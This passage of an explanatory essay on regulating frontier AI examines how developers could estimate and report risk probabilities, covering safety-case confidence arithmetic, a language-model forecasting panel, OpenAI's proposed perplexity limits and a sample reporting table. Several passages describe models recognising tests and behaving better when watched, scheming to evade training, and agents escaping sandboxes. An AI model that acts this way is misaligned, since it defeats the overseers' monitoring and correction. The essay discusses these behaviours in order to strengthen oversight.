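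These results assume that the conclusion needs all seven parts. The product method also assumes that the parts are independent. The sum of doubts is the Fréchet bound from Bloomfield and Rushby's later work, which doesn't need independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. If confidence in each part is 95%, the sum of doubts guarantees at least 65% overall, and the product method gives 70%. If all seven parts could fail only together, overall confidence would be 95%. The parts of the draft argument probably share some causes of failure, since the same team and budget may cover both monitoring and shutdown.

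Both methods also penalise thoroughness. If a writer splits one claim held with 99% confidence into five smaller ones held with 99.3% each, the product drops to 96.5%, even if the longer argument is more convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, which makes it more subjective. A better solution is to find a second line of evidence that is unlikely to share the first one's flaws.

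Some safety engineers avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report how many of the known defeaters the writer has resolved, such as eight out of ten. This count is easy to check, but it doesn't indicate how serious the two unresolved ones are.

### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues did not have the time or access to consult human experts, so they experimented with a panel of language models. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, received a summary of the others' answers, and could revise its own. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

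They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and matched the outcomes better.

The test provides little evidence about whether anyone can be 99.3% sure of a claim. A forecaster with that level of confidence should be wrong less than once in 100 questions, but even a perfect score on 100 questions would support only about 97% accuracy, by the rule of three. To check such high confidence, researchers would need many hundreds of questions on which the panel claimed to be almost certain.

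The panel's answers about the draft safety case are also hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues asked how likely each of eight defeaters was to prove justified. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, although they ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around further training. Repeated runs produced similar figures, which the researchers consider an advantage because outsiders can reproduce them. However, 50 copies of one model can repeat the same mistake, much as separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs. The researchers expect that, for now, developers will use human experts, perhaps with help from AI.

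### Why AI is harder than reactors or aircraft

Reactor analysts also rely on expert judgement, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of it as a precedent. But reactor analysts can combine that judgement with records of how often pumps and valves fail. There are no such records for the worst harms from AI, and there may be no baseline to multiply. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If this doesn't happen today, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, even though AI might make such attacks possible.

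Attackers also adapt to defences, unlike a corroding pipe, so an estimate based on last year's crimes may describe methods they have since abandoned. The Cl0p ransomware gang became known for both stealing and encrypting data, but now increasingly just steals it. After police disrupted LockBit, another major ransomware operation, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. OpenAI already asks developers to track this in its training guidelines. Suppose a model completes 30,000 tests without breaking a rule. By the rule of three, this supports 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they support a limit of 1 in 100 at the same confidence. Developers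 don't know what share of the tests a model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

AI systems also change quickly. A reactor design can operate for decades, but OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026 and by around the end of that month had decided to hold back a successor. An expert panel that takes months would still have been assessing Astra at that point. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their experts estimate the effect of solving a given task, whichever model solves it. However, their method can't distinguish a model that can solve every task from a much more capable one.

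Engineers usually know what a machine is for, whereas people find new uses for a general-purpose model after its release. The draft safety case relies on monitoring to deal with unknown attacks. Assurance 2.0 then requires the developer to assess the risk that monitoring will miss one, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can assess that risk for an attack whose nature is unknown.

### Which risks are easier to quantify

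The risk from AI is easiest to estimate for frequent crimes. If AI doubled the number of successful ransomware attacks from 128 to 256 a year, investigators with good records could notice within a year and correct the risk model. Nobody could tell from experience if AI doubled the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The individual stages of a ransomware attack are also familiar, and researchers can test an AI system on several of them. The data on ransomware are still poor, because criminals don't report their failures and many victims don't report attacks.

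Researchers can also measure how much an AI system helps people with a task by comparing a group that has access to it with a group that doesn't. This works for some tasks that amateurs might attempt, but Murray and colleagues point out that nobody could run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack defence companies. These comparisons also measure only existing systems, so a developer still needs judgement to predict the effect of the next one.

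The risk from loss of control is even harder to estimate, because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour and there is no population of criminals to count. Developers can count precursors, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, which would give them data on the first step towards a disaster. The probability that an escape leads to mass deaths would still be a guess.

### Is a weak number still useful?

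Murray and colleagues argue that publishing uncertain numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree, which they can't do with a purely verbal assessment. In their own ransomware model, for example, a reader who believes there are 40 gangs instead of 10 can change that input and see the baseline quadruple. Readers couldn't have found the mismatch between the success rates of 10% and 6.4% if the paper had only called ransomware risk "moderate".

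Unreliable estimates can also support comparisons. The chance that a gang stays in contact with its malware is already 90%, so AI help at that stage can raise the overall success rate by at most 11%. The chance of running malicious code is 50%, so AI help at that stage could double the overall rate. An evaluator can use this comparison to decide what to test first, even if the estimated number of gangs is badly wrong.

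Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that confidence figures are useful for comparisons and "what if" questions, but not as absolute values. They illustrate this with two defeaters: new attacks sometimes go unnoticed for weeks, and executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. Disproving the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while disproving the second would raise it only to 0.20. Under the product method, disproving the first would raise confidence more, whatever the confidence in the other five parts.

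However, the calculation did not change which defeater they chose to investigate first. They scored each one by adding the probability that it was justified to the possible gain in confidence, then dividing by the effort of investigating it. The first scored 1.38 and the second 0.85. Without the gain in confidence, the scores would have been 1.25 and 0.81, which gives the same order. Barrett and colleagues still found that producing the estimates can improve a safety case, which is plausible because it makes people examine each step. Neither study compared the decisions people make with and without such numbers.

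Comparisons may not be enough for deciding whether to release a model, because the developer has to judge whether the risk itself is acceptable. The usefulness of a weak estimate then depends on how close it is to the acceptable level. A tenfold error like the one between the two expert panels doesn't matter if the estimate is a thousandth of that level, but if the estimate is half that level, the true risk could be five times what is acceptable.

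## What probability language should regulators require from AI developers?

Regulators could keep accepting undefined terms such as "very low" from AI developers, give each probability word a fixed meaning, require numerical estimates, or write a maximum risk into law. The table applies these four options to an invented risk, a 1 in 4,000 chance that an AI agent causes a major disaster within a year.

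| Option | What the developer or the law would state | Can outsiders check it? | Can they compare developers? | How could a developer game it? | Can a regulator enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined words | "The risk is very low" | No | No | Choose the mildest word it can defend | Only against obvious bad faith |
| Words from a fixed table | "The risk is in band 3" | Partly | Roughly | Argue its way just inside a lower band | Yes, if the developer's own records point to another band |
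| Numbers with a range and confidence | "1 in 4,000, and we are 90% confident of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000" | Partly, against records of lesser incidents | Yes, for the same event and period | Define the event narrowly or choose optimistic inputs | Easily for missing figures, with difficulty for wrong ones |
| Risk limit in law | "No more than 1 in 10 million" | Only as well as the estimate behind it | Yes, on the same condition | Revise the inputs until the result is low enough | Strongly on paper, weakly if the estimate is disputed |

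### Words, defined and undefined

One advantage of undefined words is that a developer that has no idea whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million doesn't have to pretend to know. Most safety cases for frontier AI make their arguments in words. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods from other industries will work on systems as uncertain as frontier AI, and they point out that safety engineers accept arguments in words too.

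But reasoning in words can still lead to claims that somebody could prove wrong, such as those that Apollo Research is to examine at OpenAI. By contrast, even a catastrophe wouldn't refute a claim that a risk is "very low", since improbable things sometimes happen.

The regulator could instead extend the American intelligence scale, which stops at 1%. Each further step would have to cover a factor of ten, so that "rare" might mean between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 a year, "very rare" between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on. Engineers already use such grades, called safety integrity levels, to specify how much a safety function must reduce a risk. Feakins and colleagues think that equivalent standards for AI could be useful, although engineers have long had reservations about the existing ones. Some AI developers already have numbered safety levels, but these describe what a model can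 do and how the company must protect it, and don't include probabilities.

Readers tend to ignore official definitions of familiar words, as the survey on climate reports found. A regulator could avoid this by using numbered bands instead, because readers have no preconceptions about what "band 3" means. Each band could be numbered by the zeros in its highest probability, so that band 3 starts at 1 in 1,000 and band 4 at 1 in 10,000.

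Bands tempt developers to lower estimates that fall just above a cutoff. If a risk in band 3 needs an outside review and one in band 4 doesn't, a developer with an estimate of 1 in 9,000 can avoid the review by lowering it by only a tenth, to 1 in 10,000. If the developer also had to publish the number, readers would see how close it was to the cutoff.

### Objections to numbers

The wide range in the table makes the uncertainty plain, so it avoids the false precision that people often object to in numerical estimates. An estimate of 1 in 4,127 would be open to that objection. The developer can also add a probability word to the range, since readers in the climate experiments did best when given both words and numbers.

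A developer could still hide behind a very wide range. Suppose its analysts think that 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are equally plausible. The company would like to quote the middle figure, but the average is

(0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) ÷ 3 = 0.0034,

or about 1 in 300. If the regulator asks for the average, as the US nuclear regulator does for its safety goals, a vague developer gets a worse figure and has a reason to find out more.

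A precise number can also measure something other than the risk that matters. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This shows at least a tenfold fall in danger only if the remaining cases are no more dangerous than the ones the training removed, and they could be the cases in which the model was best at hiding.

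A more serious objection is that the developer has an interest in reporting a low figure. Operators in other industries also write their own safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this arrangement to British nuclear regulation after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The reasoning was that operators know their systems best. Reporting in words instead of numbers doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and it makes a biased judgement harder to notice.

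A second estimate from outsiders with the same access would help more. If the developer says 1 in 4,000 and the outsiders say 1 in 400, an official who trusts them equally should use the average, about 1 in 730. The official can also use the gap to identify which assumptions to ask about.

The regulator must then decide who the outsiders should be. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who thinks writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, expects people with different starting assumptions about AI to reach very different estimates from the same evidence. He ties his proposed figure to the judgement of safety researchers whom both AI companies and governments respect. A regulator could use a similar rule, but it should choose the people itself, because a developer could pick experts it already knows to be optimistic.

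A company's lawyers may worry most about a later trial. If the company records a 1 in 4,000 chance of disaster, releases the model, and the disaster happens, the victims' lawyers can show the jury that the company knew the odds and went ahead. A company that fears this might forbid its staff to estimate risks, which would make it less able to reduce them.

Vague words offer little legal protection, because a memo that calls a risk "low but real" also proves that the company foresaw it. If every company had to report estimates, having one on file would no longer make an honest developer look callous. Legislators could also bar courts from treating an honest estimate as an admission of fault, while keeping developers liable for ignoring cheap precautions. California already excuses statements about catastrophic risk that turn out to be false if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Jurors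 may still dislike a company that calculated the chance of killing people, so these protections might not remove the incentive to stay vague.

### A maximum risk in law

A legal limit would settle whether an estimated risk is acceptable. In their sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues used such a limit, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Greenblatt suggests that showing a company's AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster might require keeping the total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

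If the company operates for 20 years, a risk of 0.25% is about 1 in 8,000 a year. That is 1,250 times the limit that Buhl and colleagues used, for a far worse event. Greenblatt's figure is so much higher because he weighs the risk against the lives that powerful AI might save if it arrived sooner, given that about 0.7% of people die each year. He describes 0.25% as a guess at what would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views, and is sympathetic to 1%.

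He adds that a limit for each company doesn't make much sense, because the total risk would grow with the number of companies. Ten companies at 0.25% each would create a total risk of about 2.5% if their risks were independent. He would prefer a limit of about 0.25% for the whole industry, which companies could divide by trading, as they do with pollution permits.

If leading companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, Greenblatt gives them less than a 20% chance of making a safety case that is adequate by his standard. (He wrote this when Anthropic's policy of October 2024 was current.) One reason is that a company would have to protect the model against theft by the most capable states, which he thinks no company could do in that time without crippling its own work.

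The other reason is scheming. Greenblatt gives about a 15% chance that all the evidence on scheming will look favourable, and even then he would put the probability that the model schemes at around 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer would need a further argument that the risk is lower by a factor of 12 or 13. It might argue that it could control a scheming model by restricting and monitoring it. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction achieved this way would cost more than a competitive company could bear.

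Clymer, whose 2024 paper helped bring safety cases to frontier AI, is more hopeful. He thinks developers with a couple of years for careful research could become more than 90%, or perhaps more than 95%, confident that a superintelligent system was safe. At those levels, the remaining doubt is still 5% to 10%, which is 20 to 40 times Greenblatt's limit. Both men's figures are personal judgements, not the results of calculations that a regulator could check.

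Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on if they can't make the case. He wouldn't want even the more careful ones to stop alone, because they could use their systems to reduce the risks from less careful competitors. Events in 2026 only partly contradict this expectation, because he was thinking of a pause of many years. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch.

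If he is right, a limit of 0.25% would effectively ban the most powerful systems until someone could meet it. Some supporters of a limit would welcome that, but legislators who want a ban should say so openly, because a limit that nobody can meet puts pressure on companies to produce dishonest estimates. A launch operator can base its casualty estimate on where people live and how similar rockets have failed. The estimate for an AI system depends much more on whom the developer asks, and the two panels' estimates in the ransomware study sometimes differed more than tenfold.

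Feakins and colleagues also point out that risk combines probability with severity, so if the severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest solving this with the ALARP principle and its test of gross disproportion. However, no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP helps only if somebody gives the catastrophe a finite value. At about £1.8 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be valued at about £14 quadrillion. A precaution that lowered the probability by one in a million would then be worth about £14 billion, even before any allowance for gross disproportion. ALARP would therefore still place heavy demands on developers.

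### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Regulators can limit what a model can do without estimating the probability of harm. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all frontier developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he thinks AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, so capabilities might advance faster than monitoring.

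OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea eight days later in an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. According to InfoCom, the post proposes that shared standards should limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed threshold. The limits could move as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a system that shares their aims if its abilities grew far beyond their understanding.

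Their proposal responds to Greenblatt's point about competition. If every developer has to stop at the same threshold, a careful company loses less by stopping. But the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. "Adequate" safeguards, like "sufficiently minimized" risk, also raise the question of who decides and by what test.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki uses the logarithm of this number. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early model, to below 0.8 as mathematical and hacking skills emerged. Pachocki expects further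 transformative capabilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. If the logarithm is natural, 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and 0.68 to 0.7 corresponds to about 2. Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company cuts text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any limit. In an invented example, two models predict an article equally well, but one company cuts it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. If the first model scores 0.80, the second scores

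0.80 × 1,300 ÷ 1,600 = 0.65.

Under a limit of 0.68, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this wouldn't be hard. The industry could, for instance, measure prediction per character of an agreed text. Outsiders would also need to run the test themselves. InfoCom reports that they can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

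Gaming is harder to prevent. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make its score worse while losing hardly any of the abilities it cares about. He also pointed out that under a limit on the first stage of training, developers could still add new abilities in later stages. Davidmanheim answered that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but he agreed that limiting only the first stage is not enough. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the computing power that developers use.

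The more promising part of the proposal would require developers to reach a concrete monitoring milestone before crossing a limit. A regulator could give the milestone a number and a confidence level, such as 95% confidence that monitors catch at least 99% of the violations that testers plant in a model's work. By the rule of three, a developer could show this if its monitors caught every one of about 300 planted violations, provided that the planted violations resembled real ones. An inspector could repeat the test, though passing it wouldn't establish that the model is safe.

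### Estimates that determine who decides

Regulators in older industries usually treat a risk estimate as one input to a decision. The White House rules for launching nuclear material, for example, use estimates to determine how much review a mission needs and who must authorise it.

An AI regulator could copy the launch rules. In a hypothetical version, a developer could approve its own release if it estimated the annual probability of a major disaster at below 1 in 100,000. It would need an independent review for an estimate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a government decision for anything higher. Developers would still be tempted to understate the risk, but less than under a legal limit, because a higher estimate would bring more scrutiny instead of an automatic ban. Officials could also act on a large but distant risk, whereas the "imminent" test in Anthropic's draft federal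 bill might prevent them from doing so.

A reporting rule would fit how safety engineers already work. The regulator would set the form of the conclusion, and developers could still choose how to argue for it. Feakins and colleagues object to a suggestion that developers should turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case has to change as engineers learn more about the system. They also warn that frontier AI has no body of industry standards from which to derive detailed requirements.

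Habli and colleagues would add that the estimate has to cover the whole system in its setting. A general-purpose model can't release a virus on its own. Someone hostile has to get both the model and the materials, so the risk depends on who can use the model and what other controls exist. The same model could be much more dangerous as an agent with network access than as a tool for summarising documents.

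Critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and industries have adopted them largely because the approach seems sensible. AI regulators could collect such evidence from the start by requiring developers to make estimates specific enough to compare with what later happens.

### A model reporting requirement

The central rule could be short:

> For each risk that the regulator lists, the developer must state the event, the exposure, the period, its probability estimate, a range for the probability, its confidence in that range, the evidence, the people responsible for the estimate, and the findings that would change it. If the developer cannot make an estimate, it must state the highest probability that it cannot rule out, and the regulator will treat that figure as the estimate.

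The second sentence puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a company with poor evidence would have to report a high figure.

The table applies the requirement to the risk that a developer's agents escape during training, testing or internal use and cause a disaster. All the details and figures are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An agent enters another organisation's computers without permission, and the incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage |
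| Exposure | All training, testing and internal use of the company's models, up to 2 million agent-hours a month |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Estimate | 1 in 4,000, the average of the values that the analysts consider possible |
| Range | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 90% that the true figure is within the range, 5% that it is higher |
| Evidence | Six months of logs, with 40 attempts to leave a sandbox, 2 that reached the internet and no break-ins; the judgement of six security experts on how often a break-in would become a disaster |
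| Author | The company's head of risk and four named analysts; an outside team chosen by the regulator estimated 1 in 500 |
| What would change it | Any break-in; more than 4 escapes to the internet in six months; a new model; more agent-hours than stated |

The developer would also have to show its working. Here the analysts expect 4 escapes to the internet a year. They think that 1 escape in 8 would lead to a break-in, and that 1 break-in in 2,000 would become a disaster:

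4 × 1/8 × 1/2,000 = 1/4,000.

A reviewer can now see which parts of the estimate are weak. The logs support the figure of 4 escapes fairly directly, since they show 2 in half a year. They provide almost no evidence for the 1 in 8. Even if half of all escapes led to a break-in, there would be a one in four chance of seeing none in two escapes, and the overall estimate would then be 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 2,000 is expert opinion.

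The stated confidence provides another check. The analysts see a 5% chance that the true figure is above their range. Their average of 1 in 4,000 is possible only if, in those cases, the true figure averages no more than

0.00025 ÷ 0.05 = 0.005,

or 1 in 200. A reviewer who thinks that it could easily be 1 in 20 can reject the estimate, because those cases alone would then contribute 1 in 400.

The regulator would have to define the event, or each company would choose a convenient definition. The regulator should also list less severe events. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. For reporting purposes, such a fault should count as a hazard even when the potential damage is smaller, because small failures provide most of the evidence about large ones.

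Inspectors could enforce much of this without knowing the true risk. They could penalise a developer for leaving out an item, publishing a figure that its internal documents contradict, or failing to update the estimate after a break-in. They shouldn't penalise it merely because an improbable event happened. Some of the evidence would help attackers, so the developer could send the full version to the regulator and publish a version without that evidence.

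### Scoring forecasts of lesser incidents

Nobody can test an estimate of 1 in 4,000 by waiting a year. But the regulator could ask each developer to forecast every month whether more common incidents will occur, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or a monitor failing for more than an hour. With a list of 20 incidents, each developer would make 240 forecasts a year.

A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that agents reached the internet in 4 months out of 12. A developer that had forecast 5% every month would get an average score of

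(4 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.05²) ÷ 12 = 0.30,

while one that had forecast 30% would get

(4 × 0.7² + 8 × 0.3²) ÷ 12 = 0.22.

This score rewards honesty. If a developer believes the probability is 30%, its expected score is 0.21 if it says so and a worse 0.27 if it claims 5%. A company also doesn't get a bad score merely for having incidents. A developer that expects escapes and reports them can score better than one that promises none and has a few. This matters because the companies that look hardest for incidents will find the most.

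The regulator could also check calibration, meaning whether events to which the developer gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If 100 such events are independent, the chance that 12 or more happen is less than 1% for a well-calibrated developer. Incidents tend to cluster, because one faulty safeguard can cause several, so inspectors would need more forecasts to draw a firm conclusion.

The Brier score is of little use for very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.998 and a forecast of 1 in a million scores almost exactly 1, although the second was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 6.9 for the first forecast and 13.8 for the second.

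Developers would look for easy ways to score well. They might volunteer forecasts about things that never happen, so the regulator should choose the questions. They might also stop looking for incidents so that their low forecasts look accurate. Auditors could test for this by secretly staging incidents and checking whether the company reports them. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Scoring would need both, since two companies' scores are hard to compare if the companies count different things.

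Good scores on small incidents wouldn't prove that a developer is right about disasters. In the invented example, scoring forecasts could test the estimate of 4 escapes a year and eventually the 1 in 8, but never the 1 in 2,000. Poor scores would be more informative. If 12 escapes happened in the first year instead of 4, the same calculation would give about 1 in 1,300. The regulator could then require the company to use the outside team's estimate until its own forecasts improved.
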